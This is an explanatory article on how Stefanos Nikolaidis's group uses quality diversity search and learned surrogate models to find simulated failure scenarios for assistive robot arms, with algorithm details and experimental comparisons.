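# Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues on finding human-robot interaction failures with surrogate models

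## Testing robots that work with people by searching simulated scenarios

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that work beside people or under their guidance, such as an arm that feeds someone who cannot lift a fork, or one that stamps parcels while a worker labels them. Researchers usually evaluate such a robot with a user study, in which volunteers try it out in a laboratory. To complement user studies, Stefanos Nikolaidis and his group at the University of Southern California developed a method that simulates the robot and the person together and searches for situations in which the two work badly as a team. The group first tested the method on a joystick-controlled arm, then extended it to a longer task in 2023. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same framework.

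Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives an example of a failure that a user study can miss. A robot arm helps a person steam vegetables. When the vegetables are done, the person pours the boiling water into the sink and the arm puts the pot back on the stove. This works consistently in tests with volunteers. The robot is then used in a home where the stove is far from the sink, and one day the person forgets to empty the pot. The arm picks it up, extends towards the stove, reaches the limit of what its motors can hold, and drops the pot of boiling water.

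More volunteers might not have helped, because the accident requires both an awkward kitchen and a human lapse, and a study in one laboratory rarely produces both. In *Towards Automating the Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine (2022) expects user studies alone to become infeasible because the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with their complexity. Even a tabletop test with nine adjustable numbers, each limited to ten values, has a billion versions, which is too many to simulate them all.

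### Two tasks and one robot policy

The experiments use two tasks. In joystick teleoperation, a person steers a robot arm towards one of several bottles on a table. Steering a six-jointed arm with a joystick is hard, so the robot also predicts from the joystick movements which bottle the person wants and moves the arm towards it. Engineers call this shared autonomy. A run ends when the robot's hand reaches the right bottle, or after 10 seconds.

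The package labelling task takes longer and involves three boxes on an L-shaped table. The person labels each box and the robot arm stamps it, but they cannot work on the same box at once. Each label belongs to a particular box, so once the simulated person picks one up, they head for that box whatever the robot does. The arm's stamp fits all the boxes, so the arm can change course on the way. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, took the set-up from earlier work on shared workspaces. It closely resembles the gift-wrapping experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), in which 28 people tied ribbons round boxes while a robot stamped them.

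In both tasks the robot runs hindsight optimization, a policy that Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell applied to shared autonomy in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). The policy helps from the start, whereas most earlier systems waited until they were confident of a single goal. The robot keeps a probability for each object and updates it by Bayes' rule with every movement of the joystick. An input that makes much more progress towards the left bottle than the right one raises the probability of the left. The best motion towards any one object is a straight line, and the robot averages these motions, weighting each by the probability of its object. If two bottles stand side by side at the far end of the table and the left one has a probability of 0.7, the arm moves forward at once, which is useful in either case, and drifts a little to the left.

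The name comes from a mathematical shortcut. Ideally the robot would choose the policy with the lowest expected cost given its uncertainty about the goal, but finding that policy is intractable for an arm that moves continuously. Javdani and colleagues instead first work out the lowest cost for each goal, as if the robot knew it, and then average over the goals. For an action *a*, after the person's input *u* in state *x*, the robot computes the average of Q<sub>g</sub>(*x*, *u*, *a*) over the possible goals *g*, where Q<sub>g</sub> is the cost of acting now and finishing optimally if *g* is the goal. This in effect assumes that all uncertainty will vanish at the next instant, so the robot never makes a move just to find out what the person wants. That should matter little while the person keeps steering.

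Labelling needs one more step because the arm should go to a different box from the person. For each box the person might be heading for, the robot picks the nearest other box it still has to stamp. Suppose boxes A, B and C are all unstamped, and the arm is closest to A and next closest to B. The arm should go to B if the person is going to A, and to A otherwise. If the probabilities that the person is going to A, B and C are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the arm's motion is weighted 0.7 towards A and 0.3 towards B.

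People perform well with this policy, though they do not always like it. In a grasping study with 10 participants, Javdani and colleagues found that the policy was faster and took less joystick input than an older method, but participants felt less in control, and one disliked feeling that it had "a mind of its own". In a harder feeding task, with 23 recruits, participants preferred the policy to the older method. It was a sensible first target for a search because it was widely used, seemed robust, and was hard to test in pieces, since its guessing and moving are tightly coupled.

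### Scenarios, cells and scores

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021) set out to map where hindsight optimization fails in the joystick task. A scenario is one test case, which specifies where the objects are placed and how the simulated person behaves. Nine numbers describe a scenario with two bottles. Four are the bottles' coordinates. The other five alter the simulated person's path, which runs through five waypoints on a straight line to the bottle. Each number shifts one waypoint sideways by up to 5 centimetres.

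Quality diversity (QD) search returns many good solutions that differ in chosen respects. When testing a robot, a good solution is a scenario in which the robot performs badly. The search maximizes an objective, here the time the task takes, so a high value means poor teamwork. A run in which the arm never reaches the right bottle gets the full 10 seconds. The properties along which scenarios should vary are called measures. One measure in the study is the distance between the bottles. Another is human variation, the square root of the sum of the squared sideways shifts, which is zero for a perfectly straight path. Dividing the first into 25 intervals and the second into 100 gives a grid of 2,500 cells, called the archive, and each cell keeps the slowest scenario found there so far. The QD-score is the sum of the objective over all filled cells, with empty cells counted as zero.

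A scenario might have the bottles 10 centimetres apart, two waypoints shifted by 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and the other three on the line. Its human variation is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 centimetres, so it belongs in the cell for the eighth distance interval and the twenty-third variation interval. If the arm takes 8 seconds and that cell is empty, the scenario goes in and the QD-score rises by 8. If the cell already holds a 6-second scenario, the new one replaces it and the score rises by 2. Nikolaidis places the boiling-pot scenario in the same way. Its measures are the person's rationality and the distance from pot to stove, so it belongs in a cell for low rationality and long distance, with a high objective.

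Drawing scenarios at random fills such a grid poorly, because uniform draws of the nine numbers do not give uniform draws of the measures. Distances between randomly placed objects cluster around their average. Human variation does too, because a small total needs five small shifts at once. The chance that all five stay under half a centimetre is one in 100,000, so a tester who simulates 10,000 random scenarios will probably never see the robot with a nearly perfect user.

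A different problem with searching for the single worst case is that it teaches a designer little. Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that the most adversarial scenario is easy to find and unlikely to happen, for instance a person who pushes the joystick the wrong way throughout. It is more useful to know how noisy the steering can get before the assistance breaks down, and how far apart two objects must be for the robot to distinguish them. Answering these questions requires finding a range of failures and the successes between them.

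The MAP-Elites algorithm, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in detail in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, searches for that spread directly. In the joystick study, it starts with 100 random scenarios and puts each in its cell. It then picks a filled cell at random, copies the scenario, and adds random noise to the copy's bottle positions (standard deviation 1 centimetre) and waypoints (half a centimetre). After the simulator runs the changed copy, the algorithm keeps it if its cell is empty or if it scores better than the scenario already there. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the copy. It then repeats the process from another randomly chosen cell. A scenario with fairly straight steering can produce one with straighter steering, and repeated changes can lead to corners of the grid that random sampling hardly ever reaches.

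### What the search found

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random search and with CMA-ES, a strong optimizer that samples batches of scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the slowest ones. Each method ran 10,000 scenarios in each of five trials. The comparison covered three archives, one of which replaces human variation with human rationality, an estimate of how directly the person's inputs point at the goal. The table gives the share of cells filled, followed by the QD-score.

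| Measures | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal distance and human variation, two goals | 48.4%; 7,782 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 63.0%; 11,216 |
| Goal distance and human variation, three goals | 41.9%; 7,586 | 34.5%; 7,265 | 57.4%; 11,204 |
| Goal distance and human rationality, two goals | 22.3%; 3,464 | 24.8%; 4,540 | 62.8%; 10,128 |

MAP-Elites did better in every comparison (p < 0.001), partly because the metric measures how well a method fills cells with slow scenarios, which is the goal of MAP-Elites but not of CMA-ES. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average scenario length, which in the first row is about 7.6 seconds for CMA-ES, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for random search. So CMA-ES found slow scenarios, but it filled too few cells to make a map. Coverage of 63.0% may not be far from the maximum, since Mouret and Clune note that some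 cells may be impossible to fill.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis then replayed scenarios from different parts of the archives to see why the arm had failed. As expected, the arm worked efficiently when the bottles were well apart and the steering was nearly straight, and it sometimes went to the wrong bottle when the steering was noisy. But they also found unexpected failures in which the simulated user steered almost perfectly. In one, the two bottles stand in a line in front of the robot, one close behind the other, and the user wants the far one. The arm approaches the near bottle on the way and stays there, even though the user keeps steering towards the far one.

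The cause is the cost function that the robot uses to interpret the person's movements. Each step has a constant cost α when the hand is farther than a threshold distance δ from the goal object, and a cost of αd/δ at any smaller distance d. A hand hovering at δ/4 from the near bottle therefore incurs a cost of α/4 per step if that bottle is the goal, but α if the goal is another bottle more than δ away, so the robot assigns increasing probability to the near bottle. Javdani and colleagues chose this function because they had observed that people move fast towards a distant object and slow down to line up the hand when they are close. It is reasonable when the person has reached the goal, but it misleads the robot when the hand is passing one object on the way to another.

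The simulated person made the problem worse because its commands weaken as the hand nears the next waypoint, and a weak command cannot overcome a confident robot pulling the other way. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis had the user push at full strength, the arm came free. A real person could therefore always reach the right bottle eventually, but would have to fight the robot to do it. Removing the linear term from the cost function also let the arm reach the right bottle, both in the in-line scenario and in a noisy one where it had stuck in the same way. Two scenarios are a small test, however, and the linear term does help people line up the hand with an object. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest a milder fix, which is to make δ proportional to the distance between the objects.

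The search found the in-line arrangement while varying distance and steering, even though alignment was not one of the measures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose adding alignment as a measure in a follow-up. The choice of measures limits what a designer can read off the map, but it does not limit the search to failures the designer thought of beforehand.

### Blending, collisions and a real joystick

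The same search can compare two robot policies. Linear policy blending, a common alternative to hindsight optimization, adds the person's command and the robot's command in fixed or confidence-dependent proportions. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, proved that linear blending is generally suboptimal when agreement with the operator, safety and efficiency are scored jointly. To test whether this causes problems in practice, Fontaine and Nikolaidis put an obstacle between the arm and a single goal object, gave the robot's command a weight of 0.6, and added a yes-or-no measure for collision. They generated 20,000 scenarios with one run of MAP-Elites.

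Blending filled 69% of the archive and hindsight optimization 47%. The higher figure is worse here, because many of the cells that blending filled were collisions. Some of these happened with a nearly perfect user, who steers safely round one side of the obstacle while the robot plans a safe path round the other, so that the average of the two paths hits the obstacle. Hindsight optimization produced very few collisions, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute to lags in the simulator. Among runs without a collision it was also faster, averaging 6.70 seconds against 7.95, though it sometimes ran out of time when the goal was exactly behind the obstacle. Their explanation is that hindsight optimization treats the person's input only as evidence about the goal and leaves the motion to the robot. This seems slightly inconsistent with their account of the stuck arm, in which the person's command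 is added to the robot's own. The collisions under blending don't depend on this point, and they match what the theory predicts.

Simulated failures could be quirks of the simulator, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis recreated some of the scenarios on a real robot arm, with a person supplying the joystick inputs. The failures occurred there too, but this doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. The researchers suggest a user study with objects placed as in the failure scenarios, to see whether participants behave in the ways that cause the failures.

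### The price of a simulation

These searches were practical because a teleoperation run lasts seconds. With 100 runs in parallel, one trial of 10,000 scenarios took about 20 minutes. A labelling run lasts a couple of minutes, according to Bhatt and colleagues, and at two minutes each, 10,000 runs would take a single simulator about two weeks. Most of that time would be spent on scenarios that the search doesn't keep. In the two-goal teleoperation archive, MAP-Elites simulated 10,000 scenarios and filled about 1,575 cells, so more than 8,400 runs left no scenario in the final map. Bhatt and colleagues set out to avoid much of this simulation by training a neural network, the surrogate model, to predict how a scenario will turn out before it is simulated.

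## How a learned surrogate model speeds up the search

A surrogate model makes predictions far faster than a simulator can run scenarios, but it needs varied examples to learn from, which QD search produces. The group's central idea was to run the two together, so that the search supplies training data for the surrogate network and the improving network guides the search. Early predictions can be rough because, as Nikolaidis points out, better scenarios will replace most of the early ones.

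### From card decks to game levels

The group first tried this on Hearthstone, an online card game. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021) searched for strong 30-card decks that differed in how long their games lasted and how many cards the player held. They scored each deck over 200 simulated games because luck greatly affects a single game. They trained a network to predict the scores, ran MAP-Elites on the predictions, and played the 200 games only for the decks this search returned. Then they retrained the network on the results and repeated the process.

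In the Hearthstone experiments, retraining the network during the search worked better than training it once beforehand on random decks. A search for high predictions also finds the network's mistakes. If the network overrates a certain kind of deck, the search will return many decks of that kind, and without retraining the error remains. Retraining during the search uses those decks and their actual results as training examples.

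*Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) extended the Hearthstone method to mazes and Super Mario levels, each with a single computer-controlled player. Simulating a Mario level took 53 seconds on average, while making about 1.5 million predictions took 90 seconds. The extended method, called DSAGE, has two additions. The network predicts where the player will go before it predicts the outcome, and the simulator runs only a subset of the levels that the search returns. The table gives the QD-score with and without each addition.

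| Version | Mazes | Mario levels |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 11,740 | 1,306 |
| Predicted movement only | 14,568 | 2,045 |
| Subset only | 14,205 | 4,067 |
| Both (DSAGE) | 16,447 | 4,362 |

A surrogate model does not always reduce the number of simulations a search needs. In Mario, the version of DSAGE with neither addition used all 10,000 of its simulations to reach a score of 1,306. The same search without a surrogate reached that score in 5,760 simulations, and the full DSAGE reached it in 2,464.

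Simulating only a subset of levels helps mainly because it allows more rounds of correction. DSAGE divides its archive of predictions into blocks of neighbouring cells and simulates one random level from each block. In the maze experiments this made room for about 220 rounds of simulation and retraining, compared with six or seven when every level was simulated. Bhatt and colleagues also trained the versions without subsets for just as long in total, and these still did much worse, because extra training on old data could not replace new simulation results that corrected the network's latest errors.

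A person and a robot arm at a table are harder to predict than one player in a maze, because both move at once and the boxes can be placed anywhere. Many layouts that a search might propose are also physically impossible. For the 2023 paper, Bhatt and colleagues therefore extended the surrogate to predict both partners' movements and to take the simulated person's settings as inputs. They also added a step that repairs impossible layouts, and they used newer search algorithms. This produced two methods, surrogate assisted scenario generation (SAS) and its differentiable version (DSAS).

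### Predicting movement before outcome

The surrogate consists of two networks. The occupancy network takes the scenario's parameters, which are nine numbers in teleoperation and six in labelling (the coordinates of three boxes). It predicts the share of time the arm will spend in each square of a 32 by 32 grid laid over the workspace. In the labelling task, it also predicts a second grid for the person. Teleoperation needs only one grid because only the arm moves through the workspace.

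The outcome network takes the grids and the original parameters and predicts the objective and two measures. In teleoperation, the measures are the distance between the bottles and the human variation, as before. For labelling, Bhatt and colleagues chose two alternative pairs of measures. The first pair is the smallest distance between any two boxes and the highest probability the robot ever gives to a wrong box. The second is the length of the robot's path and the total time either partner spends waiting for a box to become free.

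The intermediate grids help because the outcome depends on how the partners move, which the coordinates don't show directly. A network that predicted task time straight from coordinates would have to infer the movements with only a few numbers per simulation to learn from. The grids add 1,024 numbers for each moving partner without requiring extra simulations. During labelling, a pair of grids can also show that the person and the arm spend a lot of time around the same box, which suggests that one may have to wait.

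The best evidence for this design comes from DSAGE. In the mazes, first predicting a grid of where the player would go cut the average error in predicted path length from about 152 steps to 97, on a scale that runs to 648. In Mario, the grid did not improve predictions of the number of jumps, with an error of 6.5 without it and 7.2 with it. The grid records where the player went but not in what order, and jumps depend on the order.

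The maze result may not carry over fully to the arm. The maze grids recorded the number of visits to each square, so the path length was proportional to the total number of visits. The values in each of the arm's grids always add up to one, so the grid shows how the arm divides its time but not how long the task takes. The outcome network has to estimate the duration from the pattern of movement and the layout. Bhatt and colleagues didn't test the arm's surrogate without its grids, so the size of their benefit for the arm is unknown.

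They train the two networks separately because the two errors are on different scales and hard to balance in one total. In every round, they first train the occupancy network to match the true grids, making 100 passes through all the scenarios simulated so far. They then fix its weights and train the outcome network for 100 passes, using the predicted grids as inputs and minimizing the squared error of its predictions.

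### One round of the search

SAS and DSAS both alternate between an inner loop, which uses only predictions, and an outer loop, which uses the simulator.

1. The algorithm starts with an empty temporary archive, which has the same cells as the true one.
2. In the inner loop, a QD algorithm proposes a batch of scenarios, the surrogate predicts their outcomes, and the algorithm places them in the temporary archive according to the predictions. This repeats for many batches.
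3. The algorithm selects a subset of the scenarios in the temporary archive, repairs any impossible layouts, and simulates each one in full. Such a run is called a ground-truth evaluation.
4. The algorithm adds simulated scenarios to the true archive by the same rule as MAP-Elites. Whether or not a scenario gets in, it joins the training data, along with its real outcome and grids.
5. Both networks train on the enlarged data, and the next round begins with a new temporary archive.

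Suppose the surrogate predicts that the task will take 95 seconds in a certain layout and that the robot's probability for a wrong box will peak at 0.8. In the simulator, the task takes 60 seconds and the probability peaks at 0.5, so the scenario belongs in a different cell from the predicted one. If that cell is empty, the QD-score still rises by 60. The networks also train on the simulated result, so they should predict shorter times for similar layouts in the next round. Wrong predictions can waste simulations, but they can't put false failures into the final map, because every scenario there has been simulated.

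In the first round the networks are untrained, so their predictions are nearly worthless. The temporary archive still spreads the scenarios out according to those predictions, and simulating some of them gives the networks their first data. The search starts each round with an empty temporary archive, even though this discards the results of many predictions. Nikolaidis explains that the networks change after every round, so each new temporary archive tends to lead to different cells of the true archive. Over many rounds, this fills cells that earlier rounds missed.

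### Staying longer in good regions

SAS uses CMA-MAE to run the inner loop. MAP-Elites could run it, as it did for Hearthstone, but it changes scenarios in random directions, and some directions are much more useful than others. CMA-MAE descends from CMA-ES, the optimizer from the joystick comparison. CMA-ES ranks scenarios by their objective. The group's first adaptation of it, CMA-ME, ranks them by how much they improve the archive, so it stops optimizing the objective too soon.

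Suppose a cell holds a scenario with a value of 0.3 and the search finds one with a value of 99. The improvement is 98.7, so the search moves in that direction. If the next scenario in the same cell has a value of 100, the improvement is only 1, and the search turns away even though the new scenario is better. When high values are hard to reach, the search would do better to stay near them for a while.

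*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) solved this by giving every cell a threshold *t* that rises gradually. A scenario with objective *f* has a credit of *f* − *t*, and the search moves towards scenarios with high credit. Whenever *f* is above *t*, the scenario enters the cell and *t* becomes (1 − α)*t* + α*f*, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0, a scenario that scores 100 receives 100 in credit and raises the threshold to 50. A second such scenario in the same cell receives 50 and raises the threshold to 75. Three more receive 25, 12.5 and 6.25. CMA-ME would have credited the five scenarios with 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The two algorithms behave alike at α = 1. At α = 0 the threshold never moves, so the search becomes ordinary CMA-ES. Bhatt and colleagues set α to 0.1 for the arm, which would give the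 same five scenarios 100, 90, 81, 72.9 and about 65.6.

Gradual thresholds also help with runs that hit the time limit (100 seconds in labelling), which all have the same objective value. Under CMA-ME, another timeout in a filled cell counts as no improvement, so a search surrounded by timeouts has no indication of where to go next. Under CMA-MAE, the threshold rises a little with each visit, so timeouts in less visited cells count as larger improvements and the search spreads towards them. Fontaine and Nikolaidis proved that CMA-MAE behaves this way when the objective is the same everywhere. This matters for testing robots because timeouts are the worst failures, and a designer wants to see different kinds of them.

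As a side effect, a cell can lose its best scenario. If the threshold is 50, a scenario that scores 60 can replace one that scores 100. In SAS this happens only in the temporary archive, and the true archive always keeps the slowest run.

### Following the network's gradients

DSAS differs from SAS only in the inner loop, where it uses a version of CMA-MAE that follows gradients. The gradient of a prediction gives the direction in which to change the parameters so that the prediction rises fastest. The simulator provides no gradients, but they are easy to compute for a neural network. DSAS uses them to turn a current scenario θ into a new one:

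θ′ = θ + c<sub>0</sub>∇*f* + Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>j</sub>∇*m*<sub>j</sub>

Here ∇*f* is the gradient of the predicted objective, ∇*m*<sub>j</sub> is the gradient of the *j*th predicted measure, and the coefficients *c* set how far to move along each gradient. In teleoperation, let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the distance between the bottles and *m*<sub>2</sub> the human variation, or how noisy the steering is. Coefficients of 1, −0.5 and 0 would then push the scenario towards a longer run with the bottles closer together, without pushing the human variation either way.

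The algorithm samples many sets of coefficients from a bell-shaped distribution, predicts the outcome of each resulting scenario, and ranks them by credit as in CMA-MAE. It then shifts both the distribution and the current scenario towards the best results. With two measures, it searches only three coefficients instead of nine scenario parameters in teleoperation or six in labelling. The distribution is also simpler to learn, because describing how three coefficients vary together takes six numbers (three variances and three covariances), compared with 45 for nine parameters and 21 for six.

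This step comes from *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021), which tested it on problems with exact gradients. On one benchmark with 1,000 parameters, the gradient-based search filled every cell of the archive, while CMA-ME filled about 1.2%. The arm tasks have so few parameters that they leave much less room for such a gain. DSAS also takes its gradients from the surrogate, so they can point the wrong way wherever the surrogate is inaccurate.

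### Repairing impossible layouts

In the labelling task, the inner loop may propose scenarios the simulator can't run, such as a box hanging in the air beside the table or two boxes that overlap. The group had already faced this problem in games. In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) let a network generate levels freely, then made the fewest corrections needed to make each one playable. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) used a similar approach to generate kitchens for the cooking game Overcooked in which a human-robot team could always finish the task.

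For the boxes, Bhatt and colleagues wrote a mixed integer program, an optimization problem that combines continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices. The continuous quantities are the boxes' coordinates. Some of the choices determine which rectangle each box lies in, because the usable parts of the L-shaped table form separate rectangles. Others determine whether one box is to the left of another, to the right, in front or behind, since any of these keeps the two from overlapping. Solving the program gives the layout that meets the conditions with the smallest sum of squared distances between the boxes' proposed and final positions.

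Two boxes, each 10 centimetres wide, overlap if their centres are 6 centimetres apart along one edge of the table. The centres need to be 10 centimetres apart. The sum of the squared movements is 4² = 16 if one box moves 4 centimetres, but only 2² + 2² = 8 if each moves 2 centimetres, so the program moves both if there is room.

Repair alone would give the search little information about where the table ends. A box proposed 5 centimetres beyond the edge and one proposed 30 centimetres beyond it can both be moved to the same spot on the edge, producing identical simulated outcomes. The search could therefore drift ever further out and leave the middle of the table unexplored. To prevent this, Bhatt and colleagues subtract a penalty from the objective during the search, based on how much the repair changes the proposed layout. The true archive still records the task time without the penalty.

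The penalty is especially important with a surrogate, because a surrogate makes predictions for any coordinates, including ones far from the table, where it has little or no data. If it predicts enormous task times there, a search for long tasks will move toward those coordinates. The repair penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it counteracts these inflated predictions and keeps the search near layouts that can exist.

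## What the comparisons in simulation show

Bhatt and colleagues tested whether a surrogate improves the search by comparing SAS and DSAS with random search, MAP-Elites and plain CMA-MAE, the algorithm inside SAS, run directly on the simulator. Each method had a budget of 10,000 ground-truth evaluations. MAP-Elites and CMA-MAE also used the repair penalty, so any difference between CMA-MAE and SAS should come from the surrogate.

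The comparison covered teleoperation and labelling, and labelling was tested with each of its two pairs of measures. The researchers ran ten trials of each baseline but five each of SAS and DSAS, because they had limited access to graphics processors. The table gives the average QD-score and its standard error.

| Method | Teleoperation | Labelling: distance and wrong-box probability | Labelling: path length and waiting |
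|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS | 21,400 ± 46 | 106,875 ± 844 | 19,262 ± 183 |
| SAS | 21,043 ± 40 | 112,962 ± 573 | 18,734 ± 182 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 ± 75 | 87,400 ± 1,085 | 15,612 ± 284 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 ± 358 | 67,731 ± 576 | 18,435 ± 399 |
| Random search | 9,647 ± 25 | 62,377 ± 201 | 13,856 ± 157 |

SAS scored 17% higher than CMA-MAE in teleoperation, and 29% and 20% higher in the two labelling settings. Both surrogate methods scored significantly higher than every baseline (p < 0.001), except that neither differed significantly from MAP-Elites when the measures were path length and waiting.

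MAP-Elites did well there because small random shifts of the boxes are enough to change the length of the robot's path. It filled more of the cells for short paths and short waits, where all three boxes mostly stand in one part of the table. SAS and DSAS filled more of the other cells and found slower runs for them. Long waits are hard to preserve while changing the path length, since a slight shift of a box can make the person's goal obvious to the robot, which then goes elsewhere. A designer who wants to study conflicts over a box might therefore prefer the SAS archive despite the similar score.

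Bhatt and colleagues had expected DSAS to beat SAS everywhere, but the results were mixed. DSAS scored 1.7% higher in teleoperation, SAS scored 5.7% higher in labelling with distance and wrong-box probability, and the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.07). They conjecture that gradients help more when a scenario has more parameters, since teleoperation has nine and labelling has six. One of their additional experiments counts against this, because when they raised the number of parameters in labelling to eight, SAS's lead over DSAS grew to 13%.

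### What a QD-score can hide

The QD-score adds up the task times of all filled cells, including those with quick, successful runs, so it is not a count of failures. When Bhatt and colleagues reversed the objective to look for good teamwork, SAS found labelling scenarios that took only 31 and 38 seconds. A hundred cells with 31-second runs would add 3,100 to the QD-score, as much as 31 cells with runs that hit the 100-second limit, although a designer would learn very different things from the two archives.

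In teleoperation no cell can add more than 10 to the score, so a score of 21,400 over 2,500 cells means that at least 1,780 cells hold runs longer than 5 seconds. The score doesn't measure how many of those runs failed outright, so DSAS may not have found almost twice as many failures as MAP-Elites.

Heat maps of the archives show more clearly where the failures are. According to Bhatt and colleagues, SAS and DSAS found failures with nearly perfect steering and widely spaced bottles, where MAP-Elites found none. Nikolaidis, describing an archive from the same task, reports no timeouts once the objects are more than a certain distance apart. Both statements could be true if the failures with widely spaced bottles were slow runs that still reached the goal. A count of timeouts for each method would settle this.

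Scores from different settings are also hard to compare. The highest conceivable score is the number of cells times the time limit. The best methods reached 86% of this maximum for teleoperation (25,000), 64% for labelling with distance and wrong-box probability (175,500), and 19% for labelling with path length and waiting time (100,000). Many combinations of path length and waiting time may be impossible, which could explain the low percentage in that setting.

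### Fewer simulations, but not always less time

SAS and DSAS reached high scores early in the search, so they needed fewer simulations than the baselines to build a good archive. This saved time in labelling, but in teleoperation they took longer than the baselines to reach the same scores, because training the networks and searching their predictions took more time than the avoided simulations would have. Complete runs lasted 2 to 10 hours in teleoperation and 12 to 24 hours in labelling.

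A surrogate saves more time when each simulation takes longer. As a rough example, suppose a surrogate halves the number of simulations but adds three hours of computing, and 16 simulations run at once. At two minutes each, 10,000 labelling simulations take about 21 hours, so the surrogate saves more than seven hours overall. At 10 seconds each, 10,000 teleoperation simulations take about 1.7 hours, so halving them saves only about 50 minutes, and the search finishes about two hours later than it would without a surrogate.

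Bhatt and colleagues therefore recommend surrogates for tasks whose simulations take a long time to run. The labelling result went further than their maze and Mario experiments, in which surrogates had reduced the number of simulations but not the total time. The teleoperation scores, however, come from runs with equal numbers of simulations, not equal hours. CMA-MAE could have used the extra time to simulate more scenarios, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would have narrowed the gap.

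### How accurate the surrogate was

Bhatt and colleagues tested each trained surrogate on scenarios from a different trial of the same method. The surrogates predicted task time fairly well. In teleoperation, the average error was 0.35 seconds for DSAS and 0.64 seconds for SAS. In labelling, where a run can last 100 seconds, the average error was 3.2 to 3.5 seconds.

The surrogate was much worse at predicting the exact cell, getting only about 2 to 4% right. The table gives the average miss, counted in steps along both axes of the grid. For comparison, the last column gives the average distance between two cells picked at random.

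| Setting | Grid | Miss, DSAS | Miss, SAS | Two random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 25 × 100 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 41.7 |
| Labelling: distance and wrong-box probability | 27 × 65 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 30.7 |
| Labelling: path length and waiting | 20 × 50 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 23.3 |

On a grid of 27 by 65, the predictions missed by 11 cells, more than a third of the average distance between two random cells. Bhatt and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the predictions as "only a few cells away" from the truth. Still, the predictions were clearly better than guesses, and the misses span many cells partly because the grids are fine. On that grid, predictions of the smallest distance were off by about 2 centimetres, or two cells. Predictions of the wrong-box probability were off by 0.08 to 0.09, or eight to nine cells, because each cell covers only 0.01.

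The misses in teleoperation were avoidable because both measures can be computed from the scenario's parameters with simple formulas. The search could have calculated each cell exactly and used the network only to predict the task time.

The search works despite inaccurate predictions because it depends more on varied scenarios than on accuracy. Simulations are wasted mainly when many scenarios fall in the same cell, which is less likely when the scenarios come from different parts of the temporary archive.

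Tests of the group's earlier method, DSAGE, support this. Bhatt and colleagues took one temporary archive from each game and simulated every level in it. Only 47% of the mazes and 41% of the Mario levels ended up in unique cells. When they simulated just one level from each block of neighbouring cells, the shares rose to 97% and 94%, even though only 0.06% of maze predictions and 2.0% of Mario predictions fell in exactly the right cell. The average miss was 53.8 cells on the 256 by 162 maze grid and 14.2 cells on the 150 by 100 Mario grid.

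### Changing the robot, the penalty and the person

The surrogate methods also scored higher than the others with another robot policy, a version of policy blending in which the robot follows the joystick until it is confident enough of the person's goal, then takes over. Without changing the search settings or the design of the surrogate, Bhatt and colleagues obtained QD-scores of 41,250 for DSAS, 40,726 for SAS, 33,797 for CMA-MAE, 24,152 for MAP-Elites and 19,851 for random search. These scores are about twice those for hindsight optimization because the time limit was 20 seconds instead of 10, so they don't show that blending is worse.

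Removing the repair penalty had a much larger effect. Bhatt and colleagues ran ten trials of each method without it, using distance and wrong-box probability as the measures, and no SAS or DSAS run finished. The search exploited the network's inaccurate predictions at extreme coordinates until numerical errors occurred. CMA-MAE finished but scored significantly lower than with the penalty. MAP-Elites did about as well as with the penalty because the objective doesn't steer its random changes. Anyone who applies SAS or DSAS to a new task will probably need a similar way to keep the search close to scenarios that can exist.

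The surrogate also lost its advantage when the search could vary the person in the labelling task. In the main experiments, the simulated person always followed the same rules, and the search varied only the boxes' positions. Bhatt and colleagues also let it vary the person's speed and rationality, which is how consistently the person takes the best route to the box. They limited both to exclude unrealistically slow or irrational behaviour. The table compares the results with those for a fixed person.

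| Method | Fixed person | Varied person | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 112,962 | 120,790 | +7% |
| CMA-MAE | 87,400 | 120,687 | +38% |
| DSAS | 106,875 | 106,573 | −0.3% |
| MAP-Elites | 67,731 | 81,006 | +20% |
| Random search | 62,377 | 65,514 | +5% |

CMA-MAE, which used no surrogate, matched SAS and beat DSAS. In Bhatt and colleagues' figures, the scores of SAS and random search rose slightly, those of CMA-MAE and MAP-Elites rose a lot, and those of DSAS did not rise, although Bhatt and colleagues write that the scores of all the algorithms rose slightly.

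Their explanation is that changing the person's speed or rationality alters the person's path much more than moving a box does, which makes the outcome harder to predict. This could explain why SAS gained only a little and DSAS did not gain, but not why CMA-MAE gained a lot. Perhaps changing speed and rationality was an easy way to make the robot misjudge the person, and CMA-MAE could exploit this because it used real simulation results from the start.

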